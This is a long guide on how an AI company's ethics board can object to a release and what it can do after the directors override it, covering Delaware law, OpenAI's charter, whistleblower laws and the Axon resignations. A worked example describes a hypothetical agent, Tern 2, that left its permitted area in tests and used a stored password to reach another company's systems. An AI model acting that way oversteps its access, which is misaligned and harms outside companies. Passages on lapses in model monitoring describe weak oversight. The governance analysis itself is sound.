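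Outvoted members should be able to add a paragraph in their own words. Their reasons may show that the dispute is narrower than the vote suggests, for example if everyone accepts the danger but some prefer a cheaper remedy. Leaving out their names gives them limited protection because, as Lee, Hwang and colleagues point out, an unusual opinion often identifies its author in a small group.

Before the directors move on, the chair should ask whether they accept, amend or reject the request. Otherwise they can "note" the objection without deciding anything. The minutes should contain the request word for word, the directors' answer and reasons, any director's dissent, and the name of the person who must carry out what they agreed. If the minutes say only that "the directors discussed safety", people may later disagree about the outcome. The company secretary, who usually drafts the minutes,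 can show that passage to the ethics board within a few days. Because a written warning has legal effects, management's lawyers may want a shorter entry.

### One objection, written twice

Take the AI agent due for release on 30 April 2027. Call it Tern 2. A hurried ethics board might write:

> To the directors: Serious ethical concerns about Tern 2
>
> The ethics board is united in opposing the rush to release Tern 2, which is reckless and morally unacceptable. Autonomous agents raise serious questions about privacy, bias, employment, cybersecurity and human dignity. Tests have revealed alarming behaviour, and experts agree that such systems could be catastrophic. Management clearly cares more about revenue than about people. You must not allow the release until we can be certain that Tern 2 is safe.

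A better version, with the same invented facts behind it, would be:

> To every director and the chief executive, 8 April 2027
>
> 1. **Decision.** Management plans to release Tern 2, build 214, which maintains computer networks without supervision, to all 3,000 business customers on 30 April.
>
> 2. **Harm.** During routine work, Tern 2 sometimes enters systems it has no permission to use, including other companies' systems. We put the chance of serious harm in the first year at about 50 percent, with losses near $1 billion. Most would fall on companies that never agreed to this risk. In our published mission, we promise technology that is safe for everyone it affects.
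>
> 3. **Evidence and gaps.** An outside evaluator gave build 214 forty routine jobs on copies of customer networks. It left its permitted area in six, and in two of those it used a stored password to reach another company's system. The sample is small, so the true rate could be from 7 to 29 percent. The copies lacked some of our customers' defences. We have no evidence of this behaviour on a live network.
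>
> 4. **Management's argument.** Tern 2 repairs security flaws faster than customers can, so waiting also leaves people exposed. A competitor may release a similar agent in June.
>
> 5. **Alternatives.** (a) Delay the release for a repair and a new test. Sixty days would cost about $150 million and avert about 60 percent of the harm. (b) Release now to 50 customers we have checked, with a person approving every new connection. This would cost about $20 million and avert about 30 percent.
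>
> 6. **Request.** We recommend (a) and ask the directors to resolve: "The company will not release Tern 2 until a repaired version completes 3,000 of the outside evaluator's test jobs without leaving its permitted area. The directors will review the delay on 29 June if it has not passed by then." If the directors decline, we ask for (b).
>
> 7. **What would change our mind.** We will withdraw this objection if Tern 2 passes the test. If further evidence puts the chance of serious harm below 43 percent, we will recommend (b) instead.
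>
> Six members voted for this objection, two voted against it and two were absent. The two who voted against it prefer (b), and their reasons are on the next page.

The first version lists five harms without evidence for any of them. The second keeps only the break-ins, which are supported by a test result, and replaces "alarming behaviour" with six jobs out of forty. It drops "Experts agree" because a director could ask which experts, and it drops the attack on management's motives because that would have drawn the directors into defending people they appointed. It keeps the moral claim but bases it on the company's own mission, in line with Mayer's survey findings.

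"Certain that Tern 2 is safe" set a standard no product could meet. The new standard, completing 3,000 jobs without the agent leaving its permitted area, is strict but possible. An agent that left the area in 0.1 percent of jobs would have only about a 5 percent chance of passing, so a pass would make a rate that high unlikely. A pass would not rule out behaviour that appears only on live networks, which is one reason the objection's estimate is that the delay would avert 60 percent of the harm rather than all of it. "Stands united" was false. Reporting the real vote lets the directors see that even the two dissenters want restrictions, which is probably more persuasive than a show of unity.

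Management will most likely dispute the 50 percent estimate. The evaluator measured how often Tern 2 crossed a boundary in a test, and getting from that rate to a billion-dollar loss takes several guesses. The ethics board's chair should bring those guesses to the meeting: how many jobs customers will run in a year, how many might reach another company, and how many of those would do serious damage. If the directors accept the method but prefer lower numbers, they can redo the calculation to see whether (a) or (b) is better.

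## Using the directors' legal duties

Directors who release Tern 2 despite the objection will usually face few legal consequences under Delaware law, even if the agent does serious harm. That law governs OpenAI's for-profit company and, according to The D&O Diary's *AI Governance Is a Fiduciary Duty* (2026), roughly two thirds of Fortune 500 companies. An ethics board that threatens directors with personal ruin will therefore lose credibility as soon as they consult a lawyer. The directors' legal duties are more useful for getting a warning examined properly and for reassuring directors who want to heed it.

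Directors owe these duties to the company and its shareholders. If they breach them, shareholders can bring a derivative suit, in which they sue on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. A business that Tern 2 broke into might be able to sue the company, but it couldn't bring a derivative suit against the directors. Harm to outsiders matters in such a suit only as far as it costs the company something, such as a fine. Personal liability can therefore move at most part of the company's share of the harm onto the directors, without increasing that share.

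### Why courts leave risky decisions alone

Delaware judges start from the business judgment rule, the centrepiece of the state's corporation law according to *The Delaware Way*, an introduction on the state's website. A court will not second-guess a decision, even one that turns out to have been unwise, if most of the directors had no conflicting interest in it and they made it with due care and in good faith.

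The duty of care requires directors to inform themselves before they decide. A court will consider how long they had the papers, how critically they read them and whether they took expert advice. It normally intervenes only for gross negligence, a drastic departure from what a careful director would do. Even then the directors may pay nothing, because section 102(b)(7) of the corporation law lets a company's charter excuse them from personal damages for carelessness, which lawyers call exculpation. Exculpation does not cover disloyalty, which includes acting in bad faith, so shareholders who want money from the directors usually have to prove something worse than a hasty decision.

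The business judgment rule also protects cautious decisions, such as giving up $150 million to delay Tern 2, because these are business judgments too. The ethics board should tell the directors this, since some may believe that the law obliges them to take the more profitable course. *The Delaware Way* explains that loyalty requires directors to consider "what legal, ethical course of action" will produce the best outcome for shareholders. At an ordinary company, directors still need a reason for caution that is connected with the shareholders, such as keeping customers' trust.

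Under Section 141(e) of the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter IV. Directors and Officers*, directors are "fully protected" when they rely in good faith on reports from the company's officers, employees or committees of directors. They can also rely on anyone else the company has selected with reasonable care, on matters they reasonably believe to be within that person's expertise. Members of an internal ethics board are employees, so the directors can cite the ethics board's objection as their reason for a delay.

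But the engineers who built Tern 2 are employees too, and the section does not rank one employee's report above another's. If the head of engineering reports that a new filter has stopped the break-ins, the directors can believe that report, reject the objection and still have the section's protection. That protection requires good faith, however, which directors could hardly claim if they knew the filter had failed its test. An objection that identifies a specific error in management's report therefore has more legal effect than one that offers a competing opinion.

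Lawyers disagree about how strong this protection is. Uebler (2020) describes it as full protection that Delaware has offered for more than six decades. *Reliance by Directors* (Atkins, 2014) argues that the section, as currently applied, protects directors too little. Still, in a merger dispute, the Delaware Court of Chancery, which hears most of the state's company cases, ruled for the defendants without a trial, partly because the directors of the company DAVA had reasonably relied on advice in good faith.

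### How the oversight duty developed

The oversight duty is the main exception to this leniency. Directors must try in good faith to maintain a system that brings serious legal risks to their attention, and must not knowingly ignore its warnings. Breaching this duty counts as disloyalty, so exculpation does not cover it.

The duty is usually called the Caremark duty, after *Caremark* (1996). Caremark, a health-care company, had paid about $250 million after a criminal investigation into its payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders alleged that the directors should have discovered and stopped the payments to doctors. Advisers had told the directors that the company's practices were open to challenge but lawful. The judge approved a settlement in which the directors paid nothing, but wrote that a "sustained or systematic failure" of oversight could make directors liable.

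In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), shareholders sued the directors of AmSouth, a bank that had paid $50 million in penalties because its staff failed to report suspicious transactions. The directors had a reporting system, and the shareholders could not point to any warning that had reached the directors, so Delaware's Supreme Court upheld the dismissal of the suit. It also set out the test that courts still use. Shareholders can bring a missing-system claim if the directors "utterly failed" to set up any reporting system, or an ignored-warning claim if the directors had a system but consciously failed to monitor it. Both claims require that the directors knew they were not doing their duty.

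*Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019) was a missing-system claim. Listeria in Blue Bell's ice cream killed three people, and the company recalled all its products (Jones Day, *Delaware Supreme Court Reinforces Directors’ Oversight Obligations on Mission-Critical Subjects*, 2019). A shareholder alleged that the directors had no committee for food safety and no regular process for discussing it. According to the complaint, the company had found increasingly serious safety problems, but Mondaq reports that there was no record of the directors discussing them. The lower court dismissed the claim because it thought the shareholder was complaining about a weak system, not a missing one. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed the dismissal because the directors had apparently made no effort to monitor the safety of the company's only product.

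The case took almost seven more years to reach trial. A Blue Bell executive testified that the company had found possible listeria in 2011, and that the chief executive at the time stopped further testing and sold the products, according to Bloomberg Law's *Blue Bell Exec Says Then-CEO Rejected Testing* (2026). The trial ended in March 2026, and Bloomberg Law's *Chancery Gets Curveball in Novel Caremark Trial* (2026) said it was still highly probable that the directors would win. The court does not appear to have ruled yet. Oversight claims hardly ever reach trial. An $8 billion suit against Meta's directors and officers, which went to trial in July 2025, was perhaps the first against a public company's director to do so, according to CLS Blue Sky Blog.

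Boeing's directors have faced two of these suits, with opposite results. The first followed the crashes of two 737 MAX aircraft, which killed 346 people within six months. In 2021 Vice Chancellor Morgan Zurn let the suit proceed, ruling that the first crash was a red flag about a key safety system and that the directors "should have heeded but instead ignored" it, as Carrier Management (2021) reported. The settlement paid the company $237.5 million and required a new safety committee of directors and regular safety reports.

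In January 2024 a panel called a door plug blew off another Boeing aircraft at 15,000 feet, because workers had removed four bolts and not replaced them. Shareholders sued again, but this time Zurn (2026) dismissed the case, *In re The Boeing Co. Derivative Litigation*. The directors now discussed aircraft safety at every meeting, and the safety committee had met at least 23 times in two and a half years. Management had told them about inexperienced workers, defective parts from a supplier and staff who wrongly certified manufacturing steps as complete. A 2023 report said that efforts to correct the false certifications had not yet brought "meaningful improvement".

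The shareholders spent 95 pages listing such reports and called nearly all of them red flags. Zurn found that many described ordinary business risks, while others did not alert the directors to any particular violation or were unrelated to the missing bolts. Reports of false certifications also described how management was responding. She called these warnings "yellow flags".

Boeing's lawyers argued that if everything is a red flag, nothing is. Warnings from the anxious ethics board, which objects to half of all acceptable plans, would carry little weight in court, just as they do with the directors. A company that constantly sends its directors bad news, with a plan attached to each item, is also hard to sue. The ethics board should therefore put an objection in a separate document and ask the directors for a decision, because a paragraph in a long quarterly update will probably look like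 another yellow flag.

### Legal risk and business risk

In *Citigroup* (2009), shareholders sued the bank's directors over huge losses on subprime mortgages, alleging that they had ignored public signs that the market was collapsing. The Court of Chancery dismissed the oversight claims because the signs concerned a business risk, and evaluating such risks is the directors' job. The court thought it almost impossible for a judge to decide in hindsight whether directors had evaluated a risk properly.

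Zurn's second Boeing ruling relies on this distinction. She also quotes a 2022 decision about the hacking of the software company SolarWinds. The court in that case observed that no Delaware case had imposed oversight liability solely for failing to monitor business risk. It thought an exception was possible, but only in an extreme case.

Courts react very differently to lawbreaking, which directors cannot approve even if the fine would cost less than compliance. In *Massey* (2011), shareholders alleged that a mining company's chief executive had knowingly broken safety laws to cut costs and that he controlled the directors. The court found it plausible that the company's leaders had acted in bad faith.

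This leaves a large gap at an AI company, because much of what worries an ethics board is lawful. For Tern 2, the directors' position would depend on what the objection showed:

| What the objection shows | Kind of risk | Directors' likely position if they release anyway |
|---|---|---|
| A safer rival product will take customers | Business | Protected |
| The agent may harm outsiders, but no law forbids its release | Mostly business | Protected, except perhaps in an extreme case |
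| The agent enters other companies' systems, which may be a crime | Legal, but uncertain | Protected if they take advice and respond honestly |
| The release would breach a safety framework that the law requires the company to follow | Legal | Exposed if they know this and approve it |

The ethics board should therefore check whether each plan it contests might break a law, a regulator's order or a legal settlement. In the Tern 2 objection, it could add that entering other companies' systems may count as unauthorised access under computer-crime law, and ask for the general counsel's written opinion before the meeting. A lawyer should check that claim first, since management could easily rebut a mistaken one. But directors who often hear that a plan is dangerous because it may be illegal could start to treat lawful harm as acceptable.

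### What a written warning changes

Directors who do not know about a danger have a good defence to an oversight claim if the company has a working reporting system. An objection sent to every director removes this defence for the facts it describes. It also makes it harder for them to claim that they relied in good faith on a management report that the objection has shown to be false.

The directors do not have to agree with the objection. A court will presume that they responded in good faith, and an honest attempt to fix a problem is not bad faith just because it fails. To overcome that presumption, shareholders would have to show that the objection warned of a violation or of serious damage to the company, and that the directors consciously disregarded it. The later damage must also resemble what the objection described, so a warning about break-ins would be of little use in a suit over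 Tern 2 leaking medical records.

*Brewer v. Turner* (September 2025) suggests that a board's response can fall short if it comes too late. The Court of Chancery allowed a claim to proceed against directors of Regions, a bank, for waiting too long to end illegal practices. The plaintiff wanted them to repay $191 million that the company had paid out (Weinstein, Richter and Ranga, *Caremark Claim Survives Board's Delay in Ending Illegal Practices*).

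The other case involved eXp, an estate agency company, and allegations of sexual assault. According to Stradley Ronon's *Chancery Court Board Oversight Failures Over Alleged Workplace Sexual Misconduct*, the complaint alleged that the company had ignored outside lawyers' advice and retaliated against a director who repeatedly reported what she knew. Mondaq's *Court of Chancery Opens the Door for Expanded Caremark Liability* quotes the court's view that a response is not enough if it was plausibly "nominal, tainted by deliberate heel-dragging" and accompanied by concealment. Both courts decided only whether the claims could proceed, so nobody had yet proved the allegations.

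Carefully overriding the ethics board is therefore almost as safe legally for the directors as delaying the release. They can question management, get a second opinion, record their reasons and release Tern 2 on schedule. The oversight duty is therefore of limited use to the ethics board, but it does get the directors to examine the evidence seriously. Directors who have to explain in writing why six boundary violations in forty jobs are acceptable may prefer to impose a condition.

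### What shareholders can read

A warning matters in a lawsuit only if someone can prove that the directors received it. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets shareholders inspect some company records before they sue, if they ask in good faith and for a proper purpose. Courts used to let them see emails when the formal papers were not enough, as Mondaq's *Delaware Significantly Narrows Scope of Stockholder Inspection of Corporate Books and Records* (2025) explains.

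In March 2025, amendments to Section 220 of Delaware's corporate law limited shareholders' inspection of company records mainly to formal documents. Wyrick Robbins' *Amendment of Section 220 of the Delaware General Corporate Law* lists minutes of board and committee meetings, and materials provided to the board or its committees "in connection with the actions taken". Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Recent Updates on Section 220 Demands* (2025) notes that informal emails are not on the list. Shareholders can still get more in certain circumstances, according to Mayer Brown's *Delaware Law Alert* (2025).

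How an objection reaches the directors therefore matters legally. Shareholders probably won't see an email to the chief executive, but they should be able to inspect the same text if it is in the papers for the meeting that approves the release. If the ethics board emails the directors between meetings, it should also ask the company secretary to include the objection in the next set of papers. Inspection doesn't make a document public, and an unlisted AI company may have few shareholders willing to ask for it.

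Attorney-client privilege can also keep a warning hidden, because it lets a company withhold confidential communications made to get or give legal advice. Management's lawyers may ask the ethics board to send its objection to the general counsel and mark it "privileged". The label does not turn a test result or an ethical argument into legal advice, and Delaware courts can order a company to show privileged papers to shareholders who have good cause. But arguing over the label takes time, and a lawyer who controls the document may decide which directors see it. The ethics board can avoid most of these problems by limiting its objection to facts and recommendations and having the lawyer write any legal analysis in a separate memo.

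Some warnings are never written down. An engineer who worries about creating evidence may phone a colleague, who mentions the problem to an executive, who leaves it out of the slides. The directors can then truthfully say that nobody warned them. The lawyers' caution has some basis, since a written objection that gets no response is close to ideal evidence for a claim that the directors ignored a warning.

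If a lawyer wants as little in writing as possible, an ethics board can cite the Boeing and Blue Bell cases in reply. Shareholders obtained Boeing's papers under section 220 and quoted them at length, but the same papers helped persuade Zurn that the directors had been attentive. At Blue Bell, the lack of any recorded discussion helped the suit go forward. After the second Boeing ruling, Debevoise's *Delaware Court Dismisses Boeing Caremark Claims* (2026) advised directors to make records at the time showing that they engaged with the risks reported to them. An ethics board can offer its objection and the directors' written reply as part of that record.

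### Public benefit corporations

Directors of a public benefit corporation can count harm to outsiders directly, because they must balance it against the shareholders' interests. The law does not specify how much weight to give that harm. In the earlier example, where the company bears 20 percent of the harm, an objection from the selective ethics board justifies a delay if the directors count each dollar of outsiders' losses as at least 42 cents of the company's own.

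It also makes the balance very hard to enforce. Under the Delaware Code's *General Corporation Law, Subchapter XV. Public Benefit Corporations*, directors owe no duty to the outsiders whose interests they must balance. A decision satisfies their duties to the company and its shareholders if it is informed, disinterested and "not such that no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve". Only shareholders who together own at least 2 percent of the company can sue over the balance, though at a listed company $2 million of shares is enough. OpenAI is not listed, so the 2 percent threshold applies. Not For Private Gain values the nonprofit's stake, which was 26 percent after the restructuring, at close to $200 billion. On those figures, 2 percent would be worth about $15 billion.

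Delaware's first ruling on the duties of public benefit corporation directors came on 29 July 2026, in *Drakes Landing*. A company that finances international students had raised money on terms that would let two investors increase their stake from about 25 percent to nearly 85 percent. Other shareholders complained that the directors had not tested the market properly. *Delaware Court of Chancery Issues First Decision Addressing Public Benefit Corporations*, by Simmerman, Greecher and Griffin-Stanco, reports that the court dismissed the claims under the lenient test for balancing decisions. The court also held that when these directors sell control, they need not aim solely for the best price for shareholders, as directors of an ordinary company must. Reed Smith's *Decision of First Impression* notes that the court left open whether a stricter standard might apply to such sales.

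An ethics board at one of these companies can therefore tell the directors that they are free to choose safety over profit, even in a merger, but not that a court will make them do so. The plaintiffs in *Drakes Landing* wanted more money, and no Delaware court seems to have heard a claim that such a company gave too little weight to public safety.

UK directors have a duty somewhere between these two Delaware forms. Section 172 of the Companies Act 2006 requires them to promote the company's success for the benefit of its shareholders, while having regard to matters such as the community, the environment and the company's reputation. An ethics board can use that list to get the directors to discuss harm to outsiders, but the directors decide in good faith how much weight to give it. Negligence is riskier for them than for Delaware directors in one respect, because section 232 voids any clause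 excusing them from liability for it. However, shareholders need a court's permission to continue a derivative claim. In 2023 the High Court refused permission to ClientEarth, an environmental group that held a small number of Shell shares and wanted to sue Shell's directors over their climate strategy.

### OpenAI's mission-only rule

OpenAI is a public benefit corporation, but its directors must follow a stricter rule on safety. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records that the company's charter requires them to consider only the mission "in respect of safety and security issues", and not shareholders' financial interests. The mission is to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity. Delaware News (2025) lists the same rule among the conditions Delaware's Attorney General set for OpenAI's restructuring.

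The rule lowers the threshold in the earlier example, where a 25 percent chance of harm was enough to justify a $150 million delay. OpenAI's directors could count the $150 million only to the extent that losing it would hurt the mission. If only a third of the loss hurt the mission, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, and even the anxious ethics board, whose objections are right 15 percent of the time, could justify a delay.

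Management can try to raise the threshold again by arguing that revenue pays for safety research, or that humanity will be worse off if a less careful rival gets ahead. These arguments may be sincere, and they may sometimes be right. The ethics board should ask management to show how the particular sum would serve the mission, because otherwise "the mission" can come to include everything the shareholders want.

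The rule's scope depends on the same undefined words, "safety and security", as the Safety and Security Committee's right of approval. Not For Private Gain's *November Update* notes that the Attorneys General include "all actions and decisions" of the committee's members in that scope. An ethics board could therefore start by asking the committee to formally take up a disputed contract or release. Once the committee does so, the company will find it harder to argue that the rule does not apply. The committee can also require a halt when OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit release, so an ethics board that brings it an objection need not show that a model has crossed one.

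The ethics board should address the committee's chair, who can attend all meetings of the company's directors and must receive the same information they regularly get. It should also ask the directors to record whether they treated the matter as a safety issue and which reasons they relied on. If the minutes show that the directors justified a release by its revenue, they are evidence of a breach.

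It is less clear who would act on that evidence. Shareholders have little incentive to enforce a rule that excludes their financial interests. The nonprofit can remove the company's directors, but most of the nonprofit's directors also sit on the company's board. California's Attorney General can take a dispute over the memorandum to a court in San Francisco, though no court appears to have interpreted the rule. The memorandum also provides for quarterly meetings between the Attorney General's office and senior members of the company, where the office could ask about overrides.

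### When a safety framework becomes law

SB 53 lets California fine large AI developers for breaching their published safety frameworks, so conduct that was once mostly a broken promise can now be a violation of law. Abrams (2025) calls the act one of the first legally binding attempts in the United States to turn AI safety principles into enforceable obligations. Under the distinction in *Citigroup*, this should move some of the ethics board's objections from business risk to legal risk. If a company promises in its framework to get an outside test before release, directors who knowingly skip the test are approving a violation. The European AI Act may have a similar effect for companies that operate in the EU.

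No court seems to have applied the oversight duty to SB 53, and recent scholarship is divided on how far the duty reaches. Matera (2026), in *Corporate Oversight in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that AI "does not heighten the standard". On this view, courts will ask whether directors made a sustained effort to understand how an AI system affects risk monitoring, and whether warnings could actually reach the board. They will not judge the model's design. Matera adds that an AI system used for monitoring can affect whether a red flag appears at all.

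Stanford Law School's *The Ungovernable Machine* goes further, arguing that a company that builds self-improving AI without adequate monitoring has made a deliberate economic choice, which makes bad faith easier to establish. According to Not For Private Gain, OpenAI has acknowledged that its monitors of models' written reasoning did not run on the evaluations behind the Hugging Face incident. But a decision to save money on monitoring also looks like a business judgment, and after the second Boeing ruling a court would probably want evidence that the directors knew of a legal breach or an approaching disaster. The Stanford argument is much stronger when the company left out monitoring that a binding framework promises.

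SB 53's fines are too small to do a company serious damage, so shareholders would have a serious claim only if the violation also led to large losses, as at Boeing. Making promises enforceable also gives companies a reason to promise less, and OpenAI's second, weaker framework may be an early example. The ethics board should therefore treat the drafting of the framework as a high-risk decision, because it can't later use the directors' duty to obey the law to defend a safeguard that the lawyers left out.

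## What the ethics board can do after an override

An override is a decision by the directors to go ahead despite the ethics board's objection. Suppose the directors reply on 22 April that Tern 2 will go to all 3,000 customers on 30 April, as planned. The ethics board has eight days left. From least to most drastic, it can ask for fuller reasons, seek conditions, record its dissent, appeal to whoever can replace the directors, inform an authority, go public, or resign. It should normally start with the milder responses, which don't rule out the others.

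### Steps inside the company

The model charter already requires the directors to give reasons, so the ethics board can easily ask for any that are missing. Factual reasons are the most useful because the facts can change. If the directors relied on a competitor's planned June release and the competitor postpones it, the ethics board can ask them to vote again. A reason such as "we judged the risk acceptable" gives it much weaker grounds for asking.

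Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*, describes a letter from twenty Democrats in the US House of Representatives. Citing The New York Times, they write that two OpenAI employees told executives, months before the Hugging Face break-in, that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing. The executives reportedly rejected the warning, saying that tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. A written answer giving that reason would have let the directors decide whether the schedule was worth the risk. But carefully written reasons also make an override easier to defend in court.

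The ethics board can then ask for a condition that would cause little disruption if management is right. For example, if management has argued that Tern 2 will rarely leave its permitted area on live networks, it should accept a rule that engineers suspend the agent the first time it enters another company's system and that the directors review the logs on 30 May. Management may later present such a condition as the ethics board's approval, so the board should state in its request that it still objects.

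The ethics board can record its dissent with a dated prediction, such as "at least one customer will report an unauthorised entry by 31 July". This will not stop the release, but it can help later by adding to the ethics board's track record. The minutes should leave out working details of any unfixed flaw, since many people may eventually read them.

### Appealing over the directors' heads

The ethics board can appeal to whoever has the power to replace the directors. At most companies that is the shareholders, and at some it is a trust or a nonprofit parent. An appeal has force because the directors could lose their seats, but a shareholder vote usually has to wait for the annual meeting, which would be far too late for Tern 2. By appealing, the ethics board also shows the directors that it has lost confidence in them, and they may stop sharing drafts with it. An appeal therefore suits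 a pattern of overrides or a serious breach of duty better than a single disagreement.

The value of an appeal to a higher body also depends on who sits on it. At OpenAI, an appeal to the nonprofit would mostly reach people who also sit on the company's board. At a listed company, telling selected shareholders about an undisclosed danger may break securities law. The charter should state whether the ethics board may write to the owners, because an employee who does so without permission may breach their contract.

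### Reporting to an authority

A public authority can demand documents and impose penalties, but it may not be able to stop a release. Under SB 53, California's Attorney General can seek fines. The European Commission has the stronger power to ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Employees who report a concern are protected only if the law covers both what they report and who receives the report.

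| Law | What an employee may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | A specific and substantial danger from catastrophic risk, or a breach of the act | The Attorney General, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem | In force since January 2026 |
| EU Whistleblower Directive | A breach of the AI Act | The company or a public authority, and in some cases the public | Covers the AI Act since August 2026 |
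| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A breach of federal law, or a serious danger to public safety, health or national security | Federal regulators, the US Attorney General, Congress or the company | Bill introduced in May 2025, apparently not enacted |

SB 53 forbids retaliation against employees for making protected reports. An employee who sues has to show that such a report contributed to the punishment. The company then has to prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have acted the same way for independent reasons. That is a heavy burden, but the act protects only staff who deal with critical safety incidents. Tern 2 also might not count as a catastrophic risk, because the expected losses are near $1 billion and may come from many separate break-ins. An ethics board member who could show that the release breached the company's published safety framework would have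 a stronger claim.

The EU directive goes further by protecting some disclosures to the public. An employee can generally go public if an authority has taken no appropriate action within three months, or sooner if there is an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest. The directive takes effect through national laws, which probably would not help someone employed in California.

The federal bill, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced, would cover more kinds of danger than SB 53 and stop companies from making employees sign away their rights. A lawyer should check its status before anyone relies on it. The Defend Trade Secrets Act, already federal law, gives immunity to people who disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law.

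The members need their own lawyer for this, since the general counsel represents the company. Schuett and colleagues suggest that an ethics board could advise whistleblowers on how to protect themselves, but warn that the role is "highly delicate and could easily make things worse". An engineer who relies on a member's mistaken legal advice may lose both their job and any claim against the company.

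### Three dismissals at OpenAI

A dispute at OpenAI shows what can happen when safety staff talk to outsiders who are not officials. On 1 October 2026 the company dismissed three safety employees, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. They were not members of an ethics board, and no public account says that the directors had overridden an objection from them.

OpenAI says an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It also says the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" and that its work requires a high degree of trust. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the company found a pattern of misconduct involving multiple violations. OpenAI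 did not link the firings to the Hugging Face incident or to communication with METR, which had examined the incident.

The investigation reportedly began after a press article in September about the design of Astra. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* (2026), which summarises reporting by The Wall Street Journal, says the company suspected the three researchers of passing details of its model designs to Ryan Greenblatt, an outside safety researcher. Its security team asked them to unlock their personal phones and show their chats on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. Some of the chats reportedly used disappearing messages. OpenAI had good reason to worry about leaks, because the authorities had arrested one of its engineers a few weeks earlier for allegedly bugging a meeting room.

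In their letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak and colleagues deny being the source of the article, which they say undermined their work. Korbak was OpenAI's technical contact for METR, and says the company told him orally that it was firing him for how he had communicated with METR. Balesni was working with other companies on commitments to keep models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he consulted his managers and removed sensitive details before sharing material. Wang says OpenAI's stated reason was that she had accessed an executive's email. By her account, the company had given her access for recruiting, its IT staff failed to remove it when she asked, and when she opened a sensitive message by accident, she reported it within minutes.

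Both sides accept that there was contact with outsiders, but they disagree about what the rules allowed. OpenAI calls its policies clear, while Korbak and colleagues write that policies for the Hugging Face investigation "were being developed in real time". Disappearing messages could conceal a leak, but many people use them out of ordinary caution. OpenAI has not published the specific violations, perhaps for legal reasons, so outsiders can't tell who is right.

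The letter asks OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to avoid developments that make its models harder to monitor, and to set out how employees may work with external safety groups. The House Democrats took up the dispute on 29 October. According to Constantin, they asked Sam Altman to promise not to fire whistleblowers who share safety information, and to explain what the three had shared, with whom, and why that justified dismissal. They set a deadline of 13 November. OpenAI does not appear to have published a reply.

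SB 53 would probably not have protected conversations with METR or Greenblatt, even if those had concerned a catastrophic risk, because neither is on the act's list of recipients. An ethics board member who needs to consult an outsider should first get written permission that names the person, the subject and the channel. This would settle whether the company had approved the contact, though it wouldn't prevent every dispute. In an earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner in April 2024 over an alleged leak. He said he had only shared a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers.

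### Going public

Schuett and colleagues note that publishing a decision could cause an outcry, and that employees could sign an open letter threatening to leave. The threat's effect depends on how badly the company needs those employees. Public anger alone may do little if the plan harms only people with no ties to the company, but publicity can still reach customers, staff and lawmakers who have some power over it.

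The ethics board can also change the rules for later disputes. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees published an open letter asking AI companies to let researchers raise concerns internally and publicly without fear of retaliation (The Star, *Former OpenAI employees lead push to protect whistleblowers flagging artificial intelligence risks*, 2024). California passed SB 53 the following year. The letter was one of many influences on the debate over the act, which still doesn't protect someone who goes to a newspaper.

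An ethics board that goes public will probably lose its access to unreleased plans, and its members may face dismissal or a lawsuit over confidentiality. Going public can also cause the harm the members want to prevent. If they explained exactly how Tern 2 reaches other companies' systems, criminals could copy the method before engineers blocked it. The members can avoid this by publishing the request, the vote and the fact that the directors overrode them, while giving the technical evidence only to an authority. A charter could give the ethics board the right to go public, perhaps after a delay of 30 days. Few companies are likely to agree to this, and directors who do may write more guarded replies.

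### Axon and the Taser drone

Axon's outside ethics board is the best-documented case of an ethics board resigning over a company's decision. Before the resignations, the board persuaded Axon to leave facial recognition out of its products and to withdraw a tool for collecting data from social media, according to Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022).

Axon's ethics board spent more than a year considering a drone armed with a Taser. In spring 2022 its members voted 8 to 4 against a limited pilot study, in which police would use the drone only where it might spare an officer from firing a gun. They knew Axon might go ahead anyway, so they also specified the controls a responsible study would need. They had begun work on a public report when the company changed the plan.

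On 2 June, less than ten days after a gunman attacked a school in Uvalde, Texas, Axon announced that it was developing Taser drones to stop mass shootings. It planned to station the drones in schools and other public places and link them to cameras and AI surveillance. The ethics board had never considered this use, and for years it had warned Axon against constant real-time surveillance. Its chair, Barry Friedman, told The Markup that he had begged the chief executive, Rick Smith, to consult the board first, as its operating principles required (*Axon’s Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones*, 2023). Smith believed that the drone could save lives and that the idea belonged in the public debate about school safety, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

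Nine members resigned on 6 June. Sources differ on the board's total size. Schuett and colleagues give eleven members, The Markup gives twelve, and Government Fleet's *Axon Pauses Development of Active Shooter Response Drone* (2022) gives thirteen. The 8 to 4 vote that spring required at least twelve members, so eleven is too low for that time, though it may have been right earlier. Thirteen is possible if one member did not vote.

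Only eight members had voted against the pilot, so at least one of the nine who resigned had not opposed it. In their statement, they said they had accepted that they were "advisory only" and that Axon had rejected their advice before. They resigned because the company had broken its commitment to consult them and rushed ahead with something much larger.

Axon paused the project within days but did not cancel it. The resignations probably contributed to the pause, but the announcement had also drawn wide public criticism, so their separate effect can't be measured. In September 2022 the company set up a new advisory council, led by one of its executive vice presidents, to review a limited number of products each year. The Markup found that Axon had apparently removed the old ethics board's reports from its website.

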